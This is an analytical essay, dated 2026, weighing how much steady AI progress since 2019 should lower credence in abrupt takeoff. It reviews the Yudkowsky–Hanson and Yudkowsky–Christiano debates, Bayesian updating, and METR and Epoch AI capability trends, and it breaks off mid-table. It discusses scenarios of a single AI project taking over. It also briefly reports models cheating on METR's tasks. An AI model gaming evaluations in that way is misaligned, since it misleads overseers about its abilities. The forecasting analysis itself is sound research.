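# How Much Years of Gradual AI Progress Should Lower Credence in Abrupt Takeoff

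## What abrupt takeoff means and how evidence changes a credence

Takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this process by its now common name, recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next.

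Researchers have argued for nearly two decades about how long a takeoff would last and what the world would look like just before it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if takeoff takes years, people can test systems slightly below human level and governments can see what is coming. If it takes days, safety methods have to work on the first attempt, and whoever owns the first system controls what follows.

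Since 2019, AI has improved quickly and at a fairly steady pace. Some researchers consider this strong evidence against a sudden takeoff, while others think it is barely relevant. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much we can learn about a takeoff from the years before it, which is largely a question about probability.

### Three hypotheses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the classic statement of abrupt takeoff on 1 December 2008, in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed FOOM. "Fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Local" meant that one AI would get far ahead of everything else, until it could quickly make advances that would take humans decades. An abrupt takeoff is therefore one that lasts hours to weeks, has one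 system or group in the lead, and begins when AI has had little effect on the world.

Yudkowsky modeled how this could happen on a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction dies away; at 1.0006, it grows. After 10,000 rounds, the weaker reaction has shrunk to about 1/400 of its starting level and the stronger one has grown about 400-fold, although the two rates differ by only about 0.1%. An AI that works on its own design might behave the same way, with each improvement leading to slightly less or slightly more than one further improvement. This is a threshold model, meaning any model in which capability or impact rises sharply once AI reaches some level or gains some missing ingredient.

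Ten days later Yudkowsky wrote that the core of his argument did not require a takeoff of one week and would still hold if FOOM took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that people have kept secrets for two years before. Evidence against a takeoff of weeks is therefore not necessarily evidence against everything he defended in 2008, since he could give up the speed and still claim that a single project would outpace the rest of the world. Hanson had disputed that claim from the start. He thought that minds, like cities, improve through a great many small details, which competitors copy and trade, so that a whole economy speeds up together.

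Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, later became the best-known advocate of the gradual view. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of superhuman AI first, and those will already change the world almost as much. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Slow takeoff is the hypothesis that AI transforms the economy over several years before it becomes superhuman.

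Even a "slow" takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas Astral Codex Ten puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, which is less than 3% a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" differently, and Christiano's slow takeoff would count as moderate in his scheme. As AI Impacts summarises it, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

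Fast continuous takeoff lies between these two hypotheses. It lasts months to about two years, has no break in its curve, and is driven by AI that automates AI research. Many people who speak of a "fast takeoff" today mean something close to this. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes the view that once AI fully automates AI research, a feedback loop produces vastly superhuman systems within months. She adds that a graph of the systems' cognitive ability would still rise smoothly throughout.

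Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, reached a similar conclusion in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), which models AI progress using computing power, better algorithms and the share of research that AI does. He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily do a fifth of human cognitive work, measured by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. He expected superintelligence at most a year after that.

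Much of the current argument comes from two other researchers. Steven Byrnes defends a version of the abrupt hypothesis in *Foom and Doom 1*, whose subtitle describes the decisive system as a "brain in a box in a basement". He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are extreme, but thinks a much more powerful kind of AI could still be undiscovered. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argues by contrast that the way deep learning works makes sharp jumps unlikely.

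### Why continuous does not mean slow

In this dispute, progress is gradual when it stays near its earlier trend, however steep that trend is. A discontinuity is a single advance worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best score on a test has risen by five points a year and one new system adds twenty, that system is a four-year discontinuity. If scores rise by twenty points every year, progress is four times as fast but has no discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the second case to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is only a little above or below its neighbours.

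Christiano's own test allows a good deal of steepness. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do whatever people do, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output, and in which AI output triples every year. If human output meanwhile grows by 3% a year, the figures run like this, in arbitrary units:

| Year | Human output | AI output | World output |
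|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1 | 73 |
| 1 | 74 | 3 | 77 |
| 2 | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| 3 | 79 | 27 | 106 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 162 |
| 5 | 83 | 243 | 326 |

World output more than doubles over the first four years before it doubles within a single year. The case therefore counts as a slow takeoff, even though AI grows from about a tenth of the economy in year 2 to three quarters in year 5.

If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about a third of human output. The economy has grown by only about half over the previous four years, so this takeoff fails Christiano's test for slow takeoff. Yet the curve has no break, since AI output multiplies by the same factor each year. A prediction that takeoff won't be slow by this test is therefore much weaker than a prediction that it will be abrupt, and probabilities for the two are easy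 to confuse. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, but that estimate covers steep, smooth curves as well as sudden jumps.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why recursive self-improvement need not produce a jump. The intelligence-explosion argument gives a reason to expect very rapid progress once AI surpasses people at every relevant task, including AI research, and Christiano accepts this. But the argument doesn't establish how progress gets from today's rate to that one. A jump also requires that AI just below some level can hardly improve itself at all, while AI just above it can keep doing so. Christiano rejects this claim. He argues that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, which will already have sped up research somewhat.

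Yudkowsky's reply concerns effects more than capabilities. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, he grants that one can always find some quantity that changed smoothly. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago became self-sustaining, for example, it was already close. But earlier nuclear experiments had produced little net power, and the Wright brothers' previous prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their first successful aeroplane. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, changes society completely. Christiano's argument therefore requires both that capability grows smoothly and that impact follows capability fairly closely. A smooth record on capability tests supports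 only the first requirement.

The distinction also limits what critics of abrupt takeoff can prove from the record since 2019. Even if that record showed beyond doubt that AI will never leap from unimpressive to superhuman in a few weeks, it would not weaken the fast continuous hypothesis, which doesn't require a leap. Much of the danger that people associate with abrupt takeoff would also remain, because a year gives governments little time to grasp what is happening and respond.

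### Odds, likelihoods and expected evidence

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, defines evidence by comparison: an observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on the alternative, and counts against the hypothesis if it is less probable. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then gives the change in credence:

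new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman comes home and wonders whether her flatmate is in. From experience she puts the chance at 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. The hall light is off. It is off on one evening in ten when he is in and on eight in ten when he is out, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or 1/8. Multiplying 1/3 by 1/8 gives 1/24, so the new odds are 1 to 24 and her credence that he is in falls from 25% to 4%.

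She also hears the refrigerator humming. It hums just as often whether he is in or out, so the likelihood ratio is exactly one and her odds don't change. Listening for another hour, or another seven years, would not change them either. Evidence is diagnostic only when its likelihood ratio is far from one, and a long record is not diagnostic just because it is long.

Weak evidence can add up, though. Seven observations with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 each would together cut the odds roughly in half, provided that each adds new information. But if a threshold model makes smooth progress likely in every year until AI reaches the threshold, an observer who has already seen six smooth years may learn very little from a seventh.

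With three hypotheses, the same rule applies to each pair. Suppose someone gives abrupt takeoff 30%, fast continuous takeoff 40% and slow takeoff 30%, then learns for certain that takeoff will not be abrupt. If this news is equally probable under the other two hypotheses, their odds remain 4 to 3. Their probabilities must now sum to 100%, so fast continuous takeoff rises from 40% to 57% and slow takeoff from 30% to 43%. Credence in a takeoff that is over within about two years, whether abrupt or continuous, falls only from 70% to 57%.

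Changes in credence must also follow a rule that Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Averaged over everything a person might observe, the credence she expects to hold afterwards must equal the credence she holds now. Before opening the door, the woman should expect the hall light to be off with probability 62.5% and on with probability 37.5%. Finding it off would lower her credence to 4%, as before, and finding it on would raise it to 60%. The average of those two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, her starting credence. The more likely fall of 21 points balances the less likely rise of 35.

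It follows that if seeing something would raise a credence, failing to see it must lower that credence. Yudkowsky illustrates how people break this rule with the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. An evil life was taken as proof of a woman's guilt, but so was a good one, because witches were believed to hide their nature. A prisoner's fear and her calm were both taken as proof too. An observation can't support a charge if every other possible observation would also have been counted in its favor.

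Anyone who would have taken a sudden leap in AI ability in, say, 2022 as a sign that abrupt takeoff was coming must accept the absence of such a leap as some evidence against it. That evidence is weak if even believers in abrupt takeoff thought an early leap unlikely. Years of smooth progress count against abrupt takeoff only to the extent that they were less probable on that hypothesis than on its rivals, so critics need to show more than that the rivals predicted them.

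Years of normal economic growth do not favor gradual takeoff over abrupt takeoff, though it is easy to assume they do. World output has not yet doubled in any four-year interval. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly, so normal growth was at least as probable on his view as on Christiano's. If AI keeps improving and output still does not accelerate, continued normal growth will begin to count against slow takeoff, which requires the economy to change first.

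Steady gains in what AI systems can do are harder to interpret. They fit slow takeoff and fast continuous takeoff well, but whether they fit abrupt takeoff badly depends on what that hypothesis implies about the years before any threshold. Yudkowsky allowed in 2008 that it might take "some number of years" to bring an AI to its critical point. How much these gains should change a credence depends on how probable the record of 2019 to 2026 was under each hypothesis.

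## What each side predicted before the evidence came in

Steady progress since 2019 should lower credence in abrupt takeoff only slightly if its defenders said in advance that they expected gradual progress first. Yudkowsky wrote a great deal on the question, mostly from 2008 to 2013 and in the autumn of 2021. In 2021 he said he expected trends to hold for the time being. In the earlier years he said very little about what AI would be able to do before takeoff. He said much more about how people would build it, and later evidence went against several of those claims.

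### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky expects a threshold mainly because evolution seems to have crossed one. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain machinery but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it can't have added many in the time available. The resulting brain evolved for tasks such as making hand axes and outwitting other humans, but it was also general enough for nuclear physics and metallurgy. In 2021 he concluded that a small change in a mind's design can produce many new abilities at once, and that AI researchers might hit on such a change too.

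Christiano had already answered this in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that chimps are nearly useless at human work because evolution did not select for usefulness. The traits evolution selects for change slowly, but other traits can change very suddenly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so if general reasoning helps, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get some of it early. The first AI that has it will therefore be weak and will improve from there.

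He also put a limit on how much the example could prove. Suppose someone doubts that intelligence comes in jumps, but gives even odds that evolution neglected usefulness in the way Christiano describes and that this neglect would have produced a jump like the human one. Her view then gives the human jump a probability of at least one half. A rival view can give it a probability of at most one, so the likelihood ratio in favor of jumpy intelligence is at most two. If she starts at odds of 1 to 4 in favor of jumpy intelligence, the human example can raise them to at most 1 to 2.

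Yudkowsky accepted that a deliberate search for generality might follow a different curve, but he complained that Christiano never said which curve, or why it should be gentle enough for the economy to double over four years along the way. The complaint is fair, because if evolution is a poor guide, that removes one reason to expect a jump without giving a reason to expect smooth progress. Christiano based his expectation of smooth progress on the history of other technologies, such as computers, aircraft and solar panels.

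Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what had changed in the human brain. Cotra, who joined their discussion, asked what Yudkowsky would think if humans differed from chimps mostly in brain size. He said that would be a very different world and would affect his views on takeoff. He doubted it, because elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones, and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than early humans could. He inferred that something in the design of our ancestors' brains must have made extra size useful. Christiano replied that chimps and birds are exceptionally clever too, and that brains had been growing ever faster among both primates and birds. Much of the important change therefore seems to have come before humans and chimps separated. Yudkowsky granted that his model did not require a major redesign after that point. This weakens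 human evolution as an example of abrupt takeoff, because if most of the brain's design was already old, human evolution looks more like the enlargement of a working design.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky the same autumn, had found the human example fairly compelling until he looked into the details. He came to think that a sharp shift to culture caused part of the human jump, and that AI training will contain no such shift. He said our ancestors would also have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn culture from another intelligent species. Yudkowsky replied that AI will have advantages our ancestors lacked. Developers may well be able to run more and more of an AI, he said, while nobody can enlarge a human brain or join several together.

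Yudkowsky also took the example to imply that the years before takeoff can look entirely ordinary. He observed that humans could not outrun a cheetah until they built vehicles, so an investor who cared about speed would have backed cheetahs until very late. General intelligence beat specialized bodies only once there was a lot of it. When Christiano described progress in translation and self-driving cars as a long slog, Yudkowsky answered that the same description fits natural selection until about 20,000 years ago, if one looks only at surface effects. Christiano thought a careful observer would have noticed something much earlier, since brains had been growing fast for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds of thousands.

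### The predictions of 2008 to 2013

The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson contains the earliest checkable predictions. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn scored them in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, using a collection of about 700 pages that includes the 2008 blog posts, a 2011 live debate at the trading firm Jane Street, and later summaries by both men. 1a3orn kept only claims on which the following 15 years had produced strong evidence. For each claim, 1a3orn asked whether those years would have surprised a reader who believed Hanson more than one who believed Yudkowsky. This amounts to an informal likelihood ratio.

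The prediction most closely tied to takeoff speed was about computing power. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter far more than better hardware, while Hanson thought AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods with more computing power. Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. If he was right, a program in a basement could find the missing algorithm and overtake humanity overnight. If superhuman AI instead needs a great deal of hardware, the program would have to buy, rent or steal it, which would take time and attract attention.

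1a3orn judged that Hanson was right on this point. The modern era of deep learning is usually dated to 2012 and AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Its creators wrote their code to run on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than before within a week. Over the next eight years, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. One commenter objected that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress with today's papers and no new chips. That may be true, and it would support the claim that algorithms matter a great deal, but it would not show that a desktop from 1996 could run a human-level mind.

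Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to share very little. Every project at the time had its own design, so he thought that one AI could hardly pass on what it had learned, and that an improvement to one would not help another. He therefore expected the leading project to pull further ahead. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a wide variety of forms and then converge on a standard. By 2023 most leading systems used neural networks, very often transformers, and an improvement to the transformer helps with speech, text and images. 1a3orn scored both the sharing of learned content and the sharing of improvements in Hanson's favor.

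The idea that a small team could get ahead of the rest of the world depended on how many discoveries were still missing. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, with possibly only one or two important ones. In 2006 his institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had announced that it was raising money to build a self-improving AI itself. 1a3orn thought that AI development up to 2023 looked much more like Hanson's picture of many small improvements, but considered the question hard to judge because neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had said clearly what the world would look like if AI needed only a few insights.

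Yudkowsky got some things right. He dismissed Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, which Hanson considered a promising route to AI. He also expected AI to arrive before whole brain emulation (running a detailed scan of a human brain on a computer), while Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first. 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a small point for the emulation prediction because both men had been very unsure about dates.

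Hanson and Yudkowsky had also argued over whether AI would need humanity's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky thought the right design could skip most of it, as AlphaGo Zero later did in Go. Language models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written, fit Hanson's view better. 1a3orn named no clear winner on this question, but judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, on a small sample.

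Some of these judgments are doubtful. In a comment on the essay, Christiano said he would have judged Yudkowsky right about the sharing of learned content, because developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away. Another commenter thought it nearly impossible for two language models to exchange what they have learned. Both objections concern transfer between finished AIs. Neither disputes that laboratories build on each other's methods, which matters more for whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest.

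Christiano gave either side a clear advantage on only two groups of questions: Yudkowsky on short timelines and very general AI designs, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, massive capital investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. He added that even these questions were not completely settled, though the odds had moved very far.

None of these predictions is about how smoothly AI would improve from year to year, so they can't show whether Yudkowsky expected jumps or steady progress. But the mistake about hardware is strong evidence against a takeoff that begins unnoticed on a single computer, because that scenario requires an AI that needs little hardware. It is much weaker evidence against a threshold as such. Even during the debate, Yudkowsky had allowed that a large agency might develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start. By 2021 he was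 arguing that someone who had a working general AI could make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many chips. Plentiful hardware thus helped cause abrupt takeoff in his newer scenario, whereas expensive hardware had been an obstacle to it in the older one. The newer position is coherent, but it is a revision, and anyone whose credence in abrupt takeoff depended on the single-computer scenario should have lowered it.

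Evidence for Hanson's views does not automatically support Christiano's. Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc fits badly with the success of general-purpose learning, and one commenter judged that deep learning had contradicted both debaters. Yudkowsky says that reality turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was simpler in design and more general than he had told Hanson to expect. He remembered arguing that the brain has no special region for designing cars, but 1a3orn searched the debate and could not find that argument. Yudkowsky did say in the debate that human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, which is a claim about generality but not about simplicity of design.

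### Business as usual, then the end

In September 2021, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky to say what he expected before takeoff. Yudkowsky predicted that world output would stay on trend until the end. He argued that output is the sum of a vast number of activities, many of which depend on one another, so a great improvement in one soon runs into bottlenecks elsewhere. He also thought regulation would slow things down further. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spend far longer getting permission to sell it, and if governments stop people from building houses, they will stop AI from building them too. He also told Ngo that companies would find one profitable use for weak AI, take the profit and not try for much more.

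Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend, mostly because of his view of governments and companies. He imagined a similar world with open borders and few limits on construction or medicine, and said output there might well double before AI became dangerous. He also agreed that if AI clearly raised growth to 10% a year, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, though such growth was compatible with his own model. Abrupt takeoff could therefore still happen even if he was wrong about output.

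Christiano expected the economic effects to come first, and he was more willing to give numbers. He thought AI in any given field would gradually become more useful, match people, and then overtake them at roughly the speed at which it had been improving. It might then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. He expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve slightly, and speed up programming a great deal before anything drastic happened. He guessed that revenue from Codex, then OpenAI's new coding model, would climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double annually. He estimated spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions eventually.

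He thought people and AI together would eventually make progress in AI research twice as fast as before. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. But he expected the process to start in the middle of a huge, competitive industry. He said a major application that came from a clever idea in a field where few people were working would seriously challenge his view.

Yudkowsky's picture of the near future was closer to this than one might expect. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years but still nothing like a general intelligence, Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. He could imagine self-driving cars, a far better Codex and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry. He would not feel entitled to much surprise if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two.

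In a comment on the published exchange, Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as one in which smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. He added that both of them would tend to predict the near term by extending straight lines. This is the clearest dated statement that a leading believer in abrupt takeoff expected gradual progress first. He wrote it in late 2021, after seeing the progress of 2019 to 2021, so it counts as a prediction only for later years.

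Cotra suggested a comparison that helps explain how Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree about the next few years. Christiano thinks the equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight has already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, and AI is now improving steadily, as aircraft did in the decades that followed. Yudkowsky thinks the first flight is still to come, and that today's AI corresponds to the ships and trains that came before aircraft, which also improved steadily.

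Yudkowsky would not necessarily bet against a third year of steady results on a benchmark that already had two, partly because developers train their systems to do well on benchmarks. But across a large collection of trends, he thought more would break upward than Christiano expected, though he could not say which. He was interested in betting on such a collection if Christiano offered good enough odds, but they never settled the terms. A record with very few upward breaks would therefore be somewhat less probable on Yudkowsky's view than on Christiano's.

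Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less about takeoff itself than the labels suggest. Both accepted that an AI able to take off in two hours would come after one able to do it in two years. Christiano thought years would separate the two, in which case the slower system would take off first. Yudkowsky thought the gap might be much shorter. Cotra recalled him also saying that AI could take a couple of years to go from below human level to above it if the process resembled the scaling up of AlphaGo.

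Each man held beliefs that his takeoff model did not depend on. For example, Christiano expected competitors to erode Nvidia's large markup on its AI chips. A reader could think he was completely wrong about this and still be just as confident in slow takeoff.

### The village idiot and Einstein

One of Yudkowsky's older claims does cover the years before a threshold. He argued that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on any scale that also includes animals and superhuman AI, because the two have almost the same brain. An AI climbing that scale would spend a long time below the village idiot and then quickly pass Einstein. This follows fairly directly from the chimpanzee argument. If one core ability makes the difference between chimps and people, a machine that acquires it should move through the range of human talent quickly.

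By 2021 Yudkowsky admitted that the human range was a little wider than he used to think, since DeepMind's Go programs had needed a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best. He still expected AI to cross that range faster over time, as it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano also expected AI to move through the human range in years rather than decades on most tasks, so a crossing that took two or three years would not favor either view.

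Ngo tried to make the claim testable. He expected AI to become better at scientific research than a village idiot before it became generally intelligent. The village idiot already has the general intelligence that chimps supposedly lack, and differs very little from Einstein, so Ngo argued that it would be an odd coincidence if the limit of narrow AI's abilities fell exactly in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit was below the village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

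Ngo replaced the village idiot with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence, and proposed that this person study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 at answering questions. Yudkowsky would not say what share of such people would win. He objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks the way a person does, and that skill at recombining sentences is as poor a sign of scientific talent as a calculator's skill at arithmetic. He allowed that a later model might use arguments from the internet to hold its own in a debate with an economics professor and still be unable to do science. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests on which they would predict different results.

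Yudkowsky did still commit to one prediction. He said that it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AI that converses like a human and is ambitious enough to run its own company, but is still not much good at science. He did not say how long. Even so, of all his predictions about the period before takeoff, this one would do the most damage to his model if it failed, because it comes from the idea of a single core of intelligence and not from a view about regulators or chips.

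### What Yudkowsky had predicted about capabilities

Ngo also asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3, with its apparently shallow grasp of patterns, was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which he took to be close to Christiano's. Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. But GPT-3 did not persuade Yudkowsky that anyone could reach human-level performance by enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more than a thousand times GPT-3's size.

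Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had made any predictions about what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. "Not especially that come to mind," Yudkowsky answered. He said his model did not imply that he should know such things, except in "a rare flash of predictability". Ngo remembered Christiano being optimistic about language in the summer of 2018, but Christiano was then at OpenAI, and Ngo did not know how far along its internal work on GPT-2 was.

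So the early case for abrupt takeoff neither predicted steady gains in language, mathematics and programming nor ruled them out. Any estimate of how probable the model made the record of 2019 to 2026 has to come from the reasoning behind the model and from the statements of 2021. In the table, a claim is part of a takeoff model if finding it false would count directly against the model, and a side belief if the model could easily do without it.

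| Claim | Author and date | What it implied for 2019 to 2026 | Takeoff model or side belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms matter far more than computing power | Yudkowsky, 2008–2013 | Leading AI needs little hardware | Side belief, except for a takeoff that starts in a basement |
| AI projects gain little from each other's improvements | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Designs stay incompatible and leaders pull away | Takeoff model, for the claim that one project wins |
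| Progress comes from many small, shared improvements | Hanson, 2008 | Designs converge and rivals keep up | Takeoff model |
| World output stays on trend until the end | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Normal growth, however capable AI becomes | Mostly a side belief about regulation and business |
| Most trends hold, but some break upward without warning | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Steady scores on most tests, with a few large surprises | Trends: ordinary forecasting. Surprises: takeoff model |
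| AI passes quickly from village idiot to Einstein | Yudkowsky, softened in 2021 | Little time between humanlike conversation and good science | Takeoff model |
| AI becomes steadily more useful and attracts vast investment before it is superhuman | Christiano, 2018–2021 | Revenue and spending climb, with no great leap from a neglected field | Takeoff model |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Christiano, 2018 | Nothing definite unless takeoff has begun | Takeoff model |
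| Nvidia loses its large markup | Christiano, 2021 | Profit margins on AI chips fall | Side belief |

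## How gradual AI progress was from 2019 to 2026

Whether AI has improved gradually since 2019 depends on which measure of ability one uses and how large an advance must be to count as a jump. Critics of abrupt takeoff usually assume that progress has been gradual.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The group searched 37 technological trends for large jumps, and Katja Grace reported the results in *The search for discontinuities* (April 2020). Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. Another 53 were smaller or less certain, including five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

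The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was one of the ten. AI Impacts estimated that it was worth about 350 years of earlier progress in the speed of crossing the ocean. Defenders of abrupt takeoff have this kind of case in mind, in which a new kind of machine overtakes one that had been improving steadily. But such jumps are rare. AI Impacts found only ten in 37 trends, some of them centuries long, and because it was looking for jumps, its collection probably contains more of them than a random sample of technologies would.

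The same method works for AI if its ability follows an exponential trend:

months ahead of trend = doubling time in months × log₂(measured value ÷ value on trend)

Suppose the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months, and a new model handles tasks four times as long as the trend predicts. Four times is two doublings, so the model is 14 months ahead. If the trend had been doubling every four months, the same model would be only eight months ahead. A leap must therefore be bigger to count as a discontinuity when the trend is steeper. With a doubling time of seven months, a model three years ahead of trend would handle tasks 35 times as long as expected. If the trend predicted one-hour tasks, a model ten years ahead, the minimum for a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition, would handle tasks that take a person about 70 working years.

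### METR's task horizons

The best-known series of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Task length is used here as a measure of difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

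METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt well over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI attempt every task six times and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The AI's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

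Globaia reports that the series rose from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is about 15 doublings in seven years. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series and 131 days since 2023. METR also found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola would have been more alarming because it reaches infinity at a fixed date.

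2025 was a good opportunity for a jump because developers were spending far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and several had completed training runs much larger than GPT-4's. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by August of that year. METR measured GPT-5, which came out that month, at about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but saw no very large jumps.

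The slope of METR's trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

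Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, and that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed 30 minutes by 2025, so their later doublings probably took more improvement than the ones just before, and a chart of horizons understates how much progress has sped up since.

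METR's series provides little evidence about the second half of 2026. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in June its estimate for one OpenAI model ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). By November, the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

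### The bend of 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models released years apart. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The two accelerations may differ in size partly because of the uneven scale that Fithian found. The estimates also depend on old data, and Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

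The change came at about the time of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether these models were responsible, using four series: Epoch AI's index, METR's horizons, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared how well each curve predicted the following six months. On the first three series, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher, indicating a one-off jump, and rose two to three times as fast.

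WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for. The three series that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than it appears from the index. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend is hard to detect.

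Since the bend, the index has stayed close to a straight line. Epoch AI puts the slope for reasoning models at 14 points a year. The table below starts from o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, and compares several later record scores with a line with that slope.

| Model | Release | Index | Line rising 14 points a year | Months ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
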